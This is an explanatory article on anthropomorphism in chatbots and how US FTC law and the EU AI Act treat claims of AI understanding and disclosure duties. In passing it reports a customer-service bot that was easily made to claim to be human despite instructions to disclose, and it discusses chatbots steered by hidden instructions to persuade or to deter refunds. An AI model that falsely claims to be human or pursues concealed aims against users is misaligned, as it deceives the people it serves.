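# Anthropomorphism and claims of AI understanding in regulation and consumer protection

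## How human-like chatbots became a consumer protection question

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, such as thoughts, feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. People do this with cars, storms and pets, and they do it readily with chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language. For decades the subject interested mainly psychologists and designers. It became a pressing legal matter after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, when companies began selling chatbots to the public in large numbers and advertising them as products that understand, advise or care. A customer who believes these claims may pay for help the product cannot give, or trust its output more than its quality warrants.

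In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, warned companies in 2023 that the ordinary law on false claims covers AI. Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act includes a duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Some US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which people use for a continuing personal relationship. All of these measures relate to understanding claims, meaning statements or implications that an AI system comprehends, reasons, empathises or has expertise.

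### Why people treat machines as people

The standard early case is ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained fully how the program worked, with the stated aim of dispelling its apparent magic. The program scanned each typed sentence for a keyword, matched the sentence against a template and rearranged the pieces into a reply. In Weizenbaum's example, the user types "I am very unhappy these days". A template picks out "I am", keeps the rest and produces "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The same rule works for any words that follow "I am", whatever they mean. The best-known set of rules imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who turns the patient's statements back as questions. This role suited the program because a therapist can ask a patient to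 "tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats.

Some of the rules at the end of Weizenbaum's paper produce claims of understanding. If a user wrote "I am" followed later in the sentence by "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick", the program could print that it was sorry to hear it. If the user typed "yes", one of the four stock replies was "I understand".

A year later Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, told the story that people still repeat about ELIZA. His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, then asked him to leave the room. This is thin evidence, because it concerns one person, the witness is the program's author, and anyone typing personal things in front of their boss might want privacy. Berry and Ciston (2024), who searched archives for her name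 in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, also found signs that the sample conversation Weizenbaum published had been tidied. However, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, students and colleagues also confided in the program, and their sense of intimacy persisted after Weizenbaum explained how it worked.

Weizenbaum had also found some users very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. A sign on the typewriter reading "this is a computer" would have helped them, but the secretary already knew she was using a computer.

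Controlled experiments later studied reactions like the secretary's. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed studies in which people mindlessly applied social rules, including gender stereotypes, to computers. "Mindlessly" here means that a cue triggers a habit before considered beliefs have any effect. In one well-known design, participants rated a computer's performance either on that computer or on a different one. Those who used the same computer gave kinder ratings, but adamantly denied that they had been polite to a computer.

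In an influential explanation of why this happens, *On seeing human*, the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues (2007) trace anthropomorphism to three causes. The first is knowledge. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so a human template comes to mind first when an object seems to act, and it comes faster the more the object resembles a person. *Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) summarizes anthropomorphism on this account as a default that people correct as they learn more about the object. The second cause, effectance motivation, is the wish to explain and predict what is going on around one. "It wants to annoy me" is a poor explanation of a printer's behavior, but it still reduces uncertainty. The third, sociality motivation, is the desire for company, which makes lonely people more likely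 to anthropomorphize.

The theory therefore predicts that the same chatbot will seem more human to an isolated user than to the engineer who maintains it, and more human with a voice than without one. In Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*, Epley explains that traits such as eyes or a voice can trigger people's idea of what is human. A related study, *Who Sees Human?*, measured how strongly different people tend to anthropomorphise and found that this tendency predicts how much trust and responsibility they place in an agent. Because the finding concerns differences between people, it cannot show how much trust a company gains by adding a face to its chatbot. But it does link anthropomorphism to reliance, and consumers who rely on a chatbot can lose money or come to harm.

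*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a 2026 paper on robots, distinguishes human-likeness, which is a property of the product, from anthropomorphism, which is an inference the user makes. The distinction is also useful for law, because lawmakers cannot forbid the inference and can regulate only what companies say and build.

### Three sources of an understanding claim

An imaginary support chatbot called Maya makes the possible targets easier to tell apart. Its seller advertises that it "truly understands you". The chat window shows its name beside a photograph of a human face. When a user returns after a few days away, the chatbot displays the message "I missed you."

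The slogan is advertising that the company wrote and approved, and every buyer reads the same words. It is most likely to mislead buyers about what the product can do. A buyer may reasonably take "truly understands you" to mean that Maya will follow a complicated complaint, keep track of the background and give a suitable answer. If Maya does these things badly, the buyer has paid for a service that the company did not deliver.

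When a chatbot tells a user "I missed you", quite possibly no employee ever wrote that sentence. Modern chatbots run on language models, which generate text from statistical patterns in an enormous body of human writing, and people often write about missing each other. Claypool (2023) argues in *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report for the US advocacy group Public Citizen, that emotional language from chatbots is therefore unsurprising but not inevitable. He points out that companies already pay contractors to reduce abusive output and could also pay to reduce human-like output. If that is right, a seller cannot treat the sentence as an accident of the technology.

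The sentence misleads the user about what Maya feels, because it implies that the user's absence was in some way unpleasant for Maya. A chatbot that handles every support request perfectly could still mislead users in this way, and a useless one might not. Chatbot output is also harder to police than a slogan, since each user sees different words in private.

The name and the photograph are design elements, not sentences that could be true or false in the ordinary way, but together they can suggest that a woman named Maya is sitting at a keyboard. A user who believes this is mistaken about what the product is. A voice can have the same effect. Google's Duplex, a system for making phone calls, included human-sounding hesitations in its speech, and Abercrombie and colleagues report that people took it for a person.

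In *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation*, Samuel Levine (2023), then the FTC's director of consumer protection, distinguished deceptive design from deceptive claims. He was discussing dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. In a traditional advertising case, he said, the agency challenges a false or unsupported claim, such as losing ten pounds in a week. An interface can mislead through the colour of a button or a ticking clock, and the company can watch how customers respond and keep adjusting it. His examples were shopping pages, not chatbots, but a company can adjust a chatbot's face, voice or tone of address in the same way.

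The same source can lead to different mistakes. A photograph of someone in a white coat would suggest expertise, and a slogan can lead users to expect affection. More importantly, correcting one mistake can leave the others in place. Claypool argues that even a chatbot clearly labelled as synthetic can lead users to believe in a sentient mind behind the machine. A user who knows that Maya is software may still believe that it missed her or understood her problem.

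### The Section 5 test for deception

In the United States, the main legal tool here is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. The FTC defined "deceptive" in a 1983 policy statement and later restated the test (FTC, 2016). To count as deceptive, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably in their situation. It must also be material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do or decide.

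The opening words are broad enough to cover everything about Maya. The slogan is a representation, the photograph can count as a representation or a practice, and failing to disclose that no human is present could be an omission. Because the wording is "likely to mislead", the FTC does not have to show that anyone was actually deceived. It need not prove actual injury either, according to an outline of the law by the ANA (2025), an advertisers' trade body.

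The "acting reasonably" requirement protects sellers when a customer's misreading is unreasonable. It also lets the FTC leave alone puffery, the lawyers' term for obvious exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously. Maya's seller would surely argue that "truly understands you" is puffery, like "the best coffee in town". But under the FTC's 1983 statement, if a practice affects or targets a particular group, the agency judges reasonableness from that group's point of view. If the company markets Maya to people who live alone, the FTC would ask how a reasonable lonely person would understand "I missed you", and Epley's theory gives reason to expect that person to take it more literally.

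The FTC treats a misleading impression as material, and presumes that injury is likely, if people would have chosen differently without it. A claim about how well Maya handles problems is clearly material, because that is what a customer is buying. "I missed you" is less clear. It might keep someone subscribed for another month, or it might be a pleasantry that changes nothing, and the FTC would need some reason to think it affected the customer's choice.

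The psychological findings don't fit this test well. In law, deception means misleading someone, usually by giving a customer a false belief. The participants who were polite to a computer had no apparent false belief, and they denied having been polite. If Maya's photograph makes a user more trusting even though the user is certain that Maya is a program, the photograph has changed the user's behavior, but it is hard to say what the user is wrong about. A lawyer could answer that the user has an exaggerated impression of Maya's competence, and sometimes that will be true. Where it is not, a law against deception may be hard to apply, and the case for restricting the design itself is stronger.

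### Substantiation

Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1984, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for any objective claim about a product before making it. The evidence that provides this basis is called substantiation. How much evidence is reasonable depends on the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. An advertiser who cites proof ("tests show") needs at least the proof cited.

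The rule requires sellers to have adequate grounds for their claims, so the FTC can act against an unsupported claim without having to show that it is false. Levine told advertisers in 2023 that AI claims need substantiation, and he pointed to the agency's first case alleging that a claim about an algorithm was baseless. The defendant, WealthPress, had promised customers quick wealth from a proprietary algorithm.

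The difficulty with Maya is deciding what the evidence needs to show. If buyers read "truly understands you" as a promise of accurate help, the company can test Maya on a few thousand real support requests and count the correct answers. If they read it as a promise of something like human sympathy, no accepted test exists, and a careful lawyer would advise the company to drop the phrase.

### Three views and one question

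Three views have emerged on what the law should do about chatbots like Maya. The first is that the law should treat claims of understanding like any other selling point and punish companies that make them falsely or without evidence. The second is that it should make sure people know they are talking to a machine and otherwise leave them to judge for themselves. The third is that it should limit human-like design, at least where the risk of harm is high, because people respond to human-like cues even when they know the chatbot isn't human.

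Each of them raises the question of whether a regulator must decide if language models understand. That would be an uncomfortable job for a consumer agency. Claypool states with certainty that these systems do not understand the statements they assemble, but a case that rests on that premise gives the seller a reason to call expert witnesses who disagree.

Weizenbaum suggested a way around the problem in 1967. He argued that even two people never understand each other totally, and that no test of understanding is absolutely reliable, because being certain that someone had understood would require sharing that person's entire life experience. People still understand one another within tolerances that are acceptable for some purpose, so a machine's understanding must also mean "understanding as limited by some objective." An official who applied this view to Maya could set aside the philosophical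 question and check whether the chatbot handles the problems its seller offered it for. That check would cover much of the slogan, but not "I missed you", because no level of performance on support requests makes that sentence true.

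## The case for punishing false claims: the US Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can punish false claims about chatbots without a new statute. It has used Section 5 of the FTC Act against sellers of diet pills and get-rich schemes for decades, and supporters of this approach want it to treat sellers of AI products the same way. In 2023 and 2024, Michael Atleson, an attorney in the agency's advertising division, explained in a series of posts on the FTC's Business Blog what that would mean. The posts are unusually jokey for government documents, and in places they go well beyond advertising.

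### Atleson's advice to companies

Atleson published "Keep your AI claims in check" in February 2023. False or unsubstantiated claims about whether a product works are the agency's "bread and butter", he wrote, in a line that MarTech quoted in *FTC warns tech companies about over-hyping AI claims*. He put four questions to marketers, which the law firm Cooley summarized in *FTC Warns to Keep Your AI Claims in Check* (2023):

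1. Are you exaggerating what the product can do? A claim that holds only for certain users, or only under certain conditions, is deceptive unless the seller clearly says so.
2. Are you promising that it does something better than a product without AI? The seller needs test results that compare the two. If it has no way to get them, it shouldn't make the claim.
3. Are you aware of the risks? A seller has to look for foreseeable problems before release, and can't escape responsibility by calling another company's model a "black box".
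4. Does the product use AI at all? Using an AI tool during development doesn't count.

A company can answer all four questions without any view on whether language models understand things. The second is strict, because a seller who can't run the test can't make the claim. That would apply to a claim of understanding such as "understands you better than a call center."

In March 2023, the FTC's *Chatbots, deepfakes, and voice clones* turned from false claims about AI to deception carried out with it. According to the post, Section 5 can apply to anyone who makes, sells or uses a tool that is "effectively designed to deceive", even if deception is not its intended or only purpose. Warning customers against misuse would not be enough. The post also advises makers of helpful tools to ask whether the tool really needs to emulate a human or would work just as well looking and talking like a bot.

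Two months later, in *The Luring Test*, Atleson explained why human-like cues worried him. People may trust a machine too much because it seems impartial, and may trust a chatbot more when it uses personal pronouns and emojis. They could easily come to think they are talking to "something that understands them and is on their side". Atleson called this trust "unearned" and said the FTC's main concern was that firms would use it to steer people into harmful decisions about money, health, education, housing or work.

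His legal argument relied partly on unfairness, which Section 5 bans alongside deception. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Unlike deception, unfairness requires no false belief, so the FTC could challenge the photograph beside Maya's name even if customers know that Maya is a program. But the FTC would have to show substantial injury, which customers seldom suffer from feeling a little too warmly toward a support chatbot.

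In *Succor Borne Every Minute* (2024), Atleson discussed bots that companies sell for companionship, romance, therapy or contact with dead relatives. He told sellers not to misrepresent these bots, noting that therapy bots aren't licensed psychologists and that "AI girlfriends are neither girls nor friends". He also warned against exploiting a user's attachment to a bot, for instance to sell more services, and said that a bot shouldn't plead with a customer who is trying to cancel.

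In the same post, Atleson remarked that some companies talk about their products having feelings, and added "they don't". He treats a disputed question as settled, but his advice doesn't depend on his answer. If a seller advertised a bot with real feelings, the substantiation rule would require the seller to have evidence for the claim, and the agency would not have to prove it false.

All of these posts are guidance on how the FTC's lawyers read the law. They are not rules, so a company can't be liable for disobeying them. The FTC still has to show that the company violated Section 5.

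### Three cases and a reversal

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It advertised that customers could sue for assault without a lawyer and generate valid legal documents in no time. In a 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's output was as good as a human lawyer's work. Under the settlement, which became final in early 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000, had to notify past subscribers about the case, and may not advertise its service as a substitute for a professional unless it has evidence to support the claim. "Robot lawyer" is a claim of understanding because it implies expertise. The FTC could challenge it over the lack of testing, without arguing about whether the chatbot understood the law.

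Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as "98 percent" accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. Independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content, according to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims*. A coin toss would score 50% on an even mix of human and AI texts. The FTC alleged that Workado had built the tool on a model suited to academic writing, so the case also fits Atleson's first question, about claims that hold only under conditions the seller doesn't mention. An order the FTC finalized in August 2025 bars Workado from describing how well its products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time.

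Cox Media Group and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, sold a marketing service called "Active Listening". They told small businesses that it used AI to pick up relevant conversations through people's phones and other smart devices, and then targeted advertisements at those people. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the companies were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The companies had also claimed that consumers had opted in, when those consumers had at most clicked through an app's mandatory terms.

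The FTC (2026) announced final orders against the three firms on August 27, 2026. Cox has to pay $880,000 and the others $25,000 each. Rijo (2026), in *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*, reports that the orders last two decades and that none of the companies admitted wrongdoing. The companies may not misrepresent the features of their marketing services, their use of voice data, consumers' consent or their geographic targeting. Each future violation could bring a penalty of up to $53,088. The main practical difference between an order and a blog post is that the FTC can seek a penalty for breaking the order itself.

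The FTC asked only whether the "Active Listening" service processed any speech, although the name suggests an attentive human listener. An expert on machine comprehension would therefore not have helped either side.

The agency's case against Rytr, an AI writing assistant, fared worse. Rytr could generate detailed product reviews for its subscribers, and the FTC alleged in 2024 that these would almost certainly be false. The resulting settlement order barred the company from selling a review-writing service. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner in the Republican minority, dissented. He later became chairman, and the FTC set the order aside on December 22, 2025.

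Advertising Law Updates' *No More Rytr's Block* (2025) gives two legal reasons. The FTC now holds that someone who supplies a neutral tool is liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that customers will use it unlawfully. The FTC also noted that the complaint never alleged that anyone had posted one of the reviews, and so had not shown a likelihood of substantial injury. The agency had a political reason to look at the case again, too, because the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended that it review past enforcement for theories that "unduly burden AI innovation".

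The reversal weakens Atleson's March 2023 warning about tools that are effectively designed to deceive, but it does much less to weaken the rule against false advertising. Ferguson had supported the DoNotPay settlement, and the FTC finalized the Workado and Cox orders while he was chairman. Under both administrations, the agency acted against sellers that made false statements about their own products, but it retreated from blaming toolmakers for what their customers might do.

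### The removal of the guidance

In March 2025 the FTC deleted more than 300 posts from its website, most of them from when Lina Khan led the agency, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*. The deleted posts included four years of business guidance, among them *The Luring Test*, which the FTC had boasted about after the Aspen Institute's Aspen Digital program gave it an award for describing AI clearly. At least three more AI posts disappeared later in 2025. When Khan's FTC disagreed with its predecessors' guidance, it put warning labels on it, according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*. The article also reports an FTC source's concern that the deletions broke federal records law.

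The deletions did not change what companies may lawfully do, because Section 5 is a statute that only Congress can repeal. The 1983 statement on deception and the 1984 policy on substantiation also carry more authority than a staff attorney's opinion. But companies lost a guide to how the FTC might enforce the law. In 2023, a firm designing a companion chatbot had reason to think the FTC might object if the bot sent messages begging users to stay. By late 2025, it had less reason to expect that, although a future commission could bring such a case under the same statute.

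The FTC returned to companion chatbots in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. It said that chatbots can mimic human emotions and intentions and may lead young users to trust them as friends, a point close to Atleson's. But the FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry and did not accuse any company of breaking the law, so any penalty would need a separate case.

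### The 2026 proposal on accuracy

In July 2026 the agency proposed a much more ambitious reading of what AI companies promise and voted 2-0 to seek public comment (FTC, 2026). President Trump had directed it to do so in a December 2025 executive order on state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

*FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), written by lawyers at Covington for Inside Privacy, sets out the argument. AI companies tell the public, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to give accurate, objective and useful answers within the limits of the technology. Consumers reasonably believe this. If a company then deliberately steers its system toward another objective without telling them, it has misled them about the product. Ordinary mistakes generally don't raise this concern. These include "hallucinations",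 in which a model produces false statements because the technology is imperfect.

Suppose a company sells a system that ranks job applicants. Colorado's AI law could make the company liable if the rankings turn out to be discriminatory, so the company adjusts them. Under the FTC's theory, the company has deceived an employer who expected the unadjusted ranking and doesn't know about the change. The company could not use Colorado's law as a defense. The FTC also argues that federal law overrides a state law to the extent that the two conflict.

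In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC accepts that a company may avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. The disclosure must be prominent enough to change what people expect, and the further the system departs from those expectations, the more prominent the disclosure must be.

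At the end of August 2026, a month after comments closed, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's statement as proposed. Even a final version would have limited force, because a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, as the law firm BCLP notes in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). The FTC would be telling companies what it intends to argue, and a court would still decide whether it is right.

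### The free speech objection

In their joint *Comments* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The three US nonprofits campaign on technology and free expression, and had supported ordinary deception cases against technology companies. They object mainly on the basis of the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to control speech. Developers decide what a model learns from, which answers to reward and how it should behave, and the groups regard these as editorial choices, like a newspaper's. They ask readers to imagine a federal agency telling newspapers that, because they promise the truth, they must either drop an undisclosed ideological slant or print a disclaimer that satisfies the agency.

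The groups also argue that the proposal is one-sided. The FTC's examples of suspect objectives include correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "so-called 'equity'". A later commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate or vaccines, and the groups say they would oppose that too.

For the groups, disclosure does not solve the problem. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Zauderer*, the government can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". A statement that a company has put ideology ahead of accuracy is an admission about its values, and the company may sincerely reject it. The groups suggest factual alternatives, such as publishing a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives it. Publishing the prompt seems to address the FTC's stated worry better than the FTC's own disclaimer,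 because readers could see some of the steering directly, though not any that happened in training.

Another of their objections does not depend on the First Amendment. The FTC requires sellers to substantiate their product claims, yet it cited no survey, study or complaint data to show what consumers expect from AI. The marketing it quoted differs between companies. xAI advertises its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic advertises Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", and a buyer who has read both might well expect the two chatbots to behave differently. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, similarly complains that the agency identified no false advertisement or deceived consumer.

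Some critics accept part of the theory. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, considers the concern genuine and argues that people who rely on AI for consequential decisions deserve to know when its designers gave it objectives materially different from those users would expect. That principle is sound when the hidden objective is concrete, such as promoting a sponsor's products, but it is much harder to apply to "accuracy" in general. The three nonprofits point out that there is no clear way to call the overall behavior of a chatbot's model or a search engine accurate, even though a single fact in a chatbot's answer can be right or wrong.

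### Maya under the false-claims approach

If Maya's seller replaced "truly understands you" with "solves nine out of ten billing complaints", the FTC could treat the new claim much as it treated Workado's claims about its detector. The seller would need results from a fair sample of real complaints and a definition of "solves" that customers would accept, so closing the ticket wouldn't be enough. If it had tested only easy complaints, it would have to say so. If it claimed that Maya was as good as a human agent, it would need the kind of comparison that DoNotPay never made. People who disagreed about whether language models understand anything could still agree on whether the evidence supported these claims.

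The original slogan is harder to judge, because the FTC first has to establish what buyers take it to mean. The word "understands" doesn't give the FTC a standard to test the product against, as "lawyer" did in DoNotPay's case. The rest of the advertisement might show whether buyers expect accurate help or sympathy. The FTC would be wise to survey buyers as well, because a seller could otherwise make the same complaint about missing evidence that the nonprofits made in 2026.

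If the survey showed that buyers took nothing definite from the phrase, the seller could keep using it as puffery. This gives companies a perverse incentive to be vague, because a firm that makes a specific promise about Maya has to test it, while a competitor that says its chatbot "gets you" may not have to test anything.

Under the reasoning in the 2026 proposal, a vague slogan could imply a claim specific enough to be proved false. For example, the seller might secretly instruct Maya to talk customers out of refunds. "Truly understands you", in a friendly voice, arguably implies that Maya is there to help the customer. The instruction contradicts that, and the FTC could prove the instruction existed from the company's own documents. It would not have to decide whether Maya has intentions, because only the seller's intentions are at issue.

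"I missed you" remains the hardest of Maya's claims to punish. DoNotPay, Workado and Cox all got into trouble over claims in their own marketing, while a chatbot's output raises the free speech problem directly. The three nonprofits accept that the FTC can police marketing, but say it may not regulate the substance of AI output. The agency would have a stronger case if Maya produced the sentence whenever a customer tried to cancel. The sentence would then serve as a sales pitch, and the company could measure its effect by showing it to half of the departing customers and comparing how many in each group stayed.

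## The case for telling people they are talking to a machine: the EU AI Act

A disclosure duty legally requires telling people that they are interacting with an AI system. It avoids the FTC's difficulty in establishing what buyers take "truly understands you" to mean, because people can agree that a product is a chatbot even when they disagree about whether it understands its users.

### California's bot law

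The California Legislature passed a narrow disclosure law, *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), well before ChatGPT. In force since July 1, 2019, it restricts the use of online bots that pose as people. It defines a bot as an automated account whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, not the work of a person. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable.

The law applies only if whoever uses the bot intends to mislead people about its artificial identity, and does so to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. The goal must also be to bring about a sale or influence a vote. If Maya's seller let customers believe that a woman was answering their billing complaints, the seller would not break this law as long as Maya gave accurate answers and sold them nothing. The law would usually not cover a companion chatbot that posed as a human friend either.

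The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) pointed out that the intent tests make a violation harder to prove. The statute sets no penalties of its own and gives deceived people no right to sue under it. The firm expected the state's attorney general to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

A 2025 California bill, AB 410, would have required every bot, whatever its purpose, to identify itself before an interaction and to answer truthfully when someone asked. *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives an example of why the second requirement might be necessary. WIRED tested Bland AI's customer service bot in a mock call from a dermatology office. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but it was easy to make it claim to be human. The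 bill stalled in committee on August 29, 2025, according to the status note on the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

### Who owes the duty under Article 50(1)

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The duty applies regardless of intent and is not limited to sales and votes. It also applies to providers based outside Europe and to free products.

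In its *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gives guidelines on how it interprets this duty. Providers must inform each person no later than their first interaction. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, even to chatbots that were already on the market. A provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two. National market surveillance authorities enforce the duty, alongside the Commission's AI Office for some systems, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain.

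The European Commission announced the publication of the guidelines on July 20, 2026, in *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Its download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes them as "adopted", but on July 20 the Commission had approved only their content, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). Formal adoption had to wait for the translations, and the guidelines would apply only from then. InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026) records that they appeared in the EU's Official Journal on November 12. Providers still had to comply with Article 50(1) from August. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

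### Which systems the duty covers

The European Commission sets four conditions. First, the product must be an AI system, which excludes simple rule-based replies such as out-of-office emails and might well exclude ELIZA. Second, its purpose must include interaction, meaning that people can give it input and get a fitting response, so a spam filter doesn't count.

Third, the interaction must be direct. When support staff review and send replies drafted by AI, their customers are dealing with the staff. But a company can't avoid the duty merely by giving employees the option to step in. Fourth, the system must interact with a human, which excludes programs that exchange data only with each other.

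AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, often deal with people who never chose to use them. The Commission wants agents to disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. An agent that phones a restaurant, like Google's Duplex, would have to tell whoever answers that it is an AI and which customer it is calling for. Providers often can't predict whom an agent will contact, so they should build it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. Article 50(1) itself covers only telling people that they are interacting with an AI system. The requirement to name the customer is the Commission's own reading, and a provider could contest it in court.

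### What counts as telling someone

Providers can choose the form of the notice, such as a banner reading "You are interacting with an AI system" or a spoken sentence at the start of a call. But the European Commission lists several notices that are not enough on their own. Calling a chatbot an "assistant" is ambiguous because many people have that job title. "This system uses LLMs" is uninformative to a customer who doesn't know that the abbreviation stands for large language models. "Services on this website use AI" doesn't make clear whether the chat window is one of those services. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough because users often don't read them.

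One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. The Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where the risks are greater, for example with children, people in emotional distress, or companions that users may become attached to. Its list also includes complaints handling, so Maya's provider might well have to repeat the notice even though Maya is only a support chatbot. The guidelines set no interval between reminders, but they include a caution about "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message because they see it so often.

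A provider must also make sure that the system discloses that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused. This is close to what AB 410 would have required in California. The Bland AI test suggests that a single instruction to the model may not be enough to comply.

### The obviousness exception

Providers do not have to tell people they are interacting with an AI system if this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This person is the "average consumer" of EU consumer law, who closely resembles the reasonable consumer in the FTC's deception test. According to the European Commission, a provider should first work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target market. It should then consider how much an average member of that audience would know and notice in the circumstances.

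A coding assistant available only to professional developers passes the test, because developers know such tools and have no reason to expect that a human is typing the suggestions. A robotic pet that looks and behaves very much like a live animal fails, because a small child or a visitor might not know it is a robot, even though the buyer presumably does.

The Commission reads the exception narrowly. There must be "almost no doubt left" about the nature of the interaction, and it isn't enough that most people have heard of chatbots. A provider can't rely on the exception if the system is open to a general public that includes people for whom its nature is less obvious, such as children, elderly people or people with certain disabilities. Maya clearly doesn't qualify, because any customer can open the chat window, and the guidelines mention a human profile picture as something that can affect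 the assessment.

EU consumer law applies even where the exception holds. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading statements and omissions about a product's main characteristics. The Consumer Rights Directive requires sellers to describe those characteristics before the customer is bound by a contract, and running on AI may be a main characteristic of a companion app. Consumer law would therefore cover Maya's slogan, and a European regulator would face the same difficulty with it as the FTC.

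### Maya with a notice

Maya's provider can comply with Article 50(1) by putting a clear notice in the chat window and repeating it from time to time. It can keep the name, and probably the photograph, as long as the picture doesn't undermine the notice. Maya can also go on telling users "I missed you", because Article 50(1) requires honesty only about whether the user is talking to an AI. If a user asked "Did you really?", the provider could meet the duty by having Maya reply that it is an AI, even if Maya then said that it had missed the user.

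This may not matter if users who have seen the notice discount such claims. The European Commission expects something similar, describing the purpose of the duty as helping people make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on AI systems and "calibrate their trust". Researchers have tested some of these predictions about how people behave.

### Experiments on notices

The best-known early experiment suggested that telling customers they are talking to a machine sharply reduces sales. Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. When the chatbot did not identify itself, it sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. When it identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot considered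 it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its ability was the same.

The notice clearly reduced customers' trust, but it is less clear that it made their trust more accurate. Customers thought less of a bot that sold as well as good salespeople, although selling well does not make a seller trustworthy. The experiment was also run when people had little reason to suspect that a fluent caller was a machine.

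*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a notice modeled on Article 50(1) in the last week of July 2026, just before the duty took effect. In the study, 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Everyone used the same chatbot, which was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it. The third saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for.

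Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no notice, by 13.1 points among those who saw only the label, and by 6.3 points among those who saw the instructions. The label also made practically no difference to how warm or manipulative people found the chatbot. Those who had read the instructions rated it colder and more manipulative.

Of the people who saw only the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, so they had not overlooked it. More likely, they already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one without a notice, 98–99% said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the people who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

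Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite two earlier findings that fit their own. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation was about as persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labeling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

The 2019 and 2026 results are consistent if a notice matters mainly to people who would otherwise think they were talking to a human. In that case, the narrowness of the obviousness exception seems a little odd, because companies must tell most chatbot users something they already know. But a banner costs companies little, and people who volunteer for an online study may be more alert than someone who answers a phone call. The 2026 experiment also measured political persuasion in a single conversation, so it can't show how a label affects someone who has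 talked to the same companion chatbot for months.

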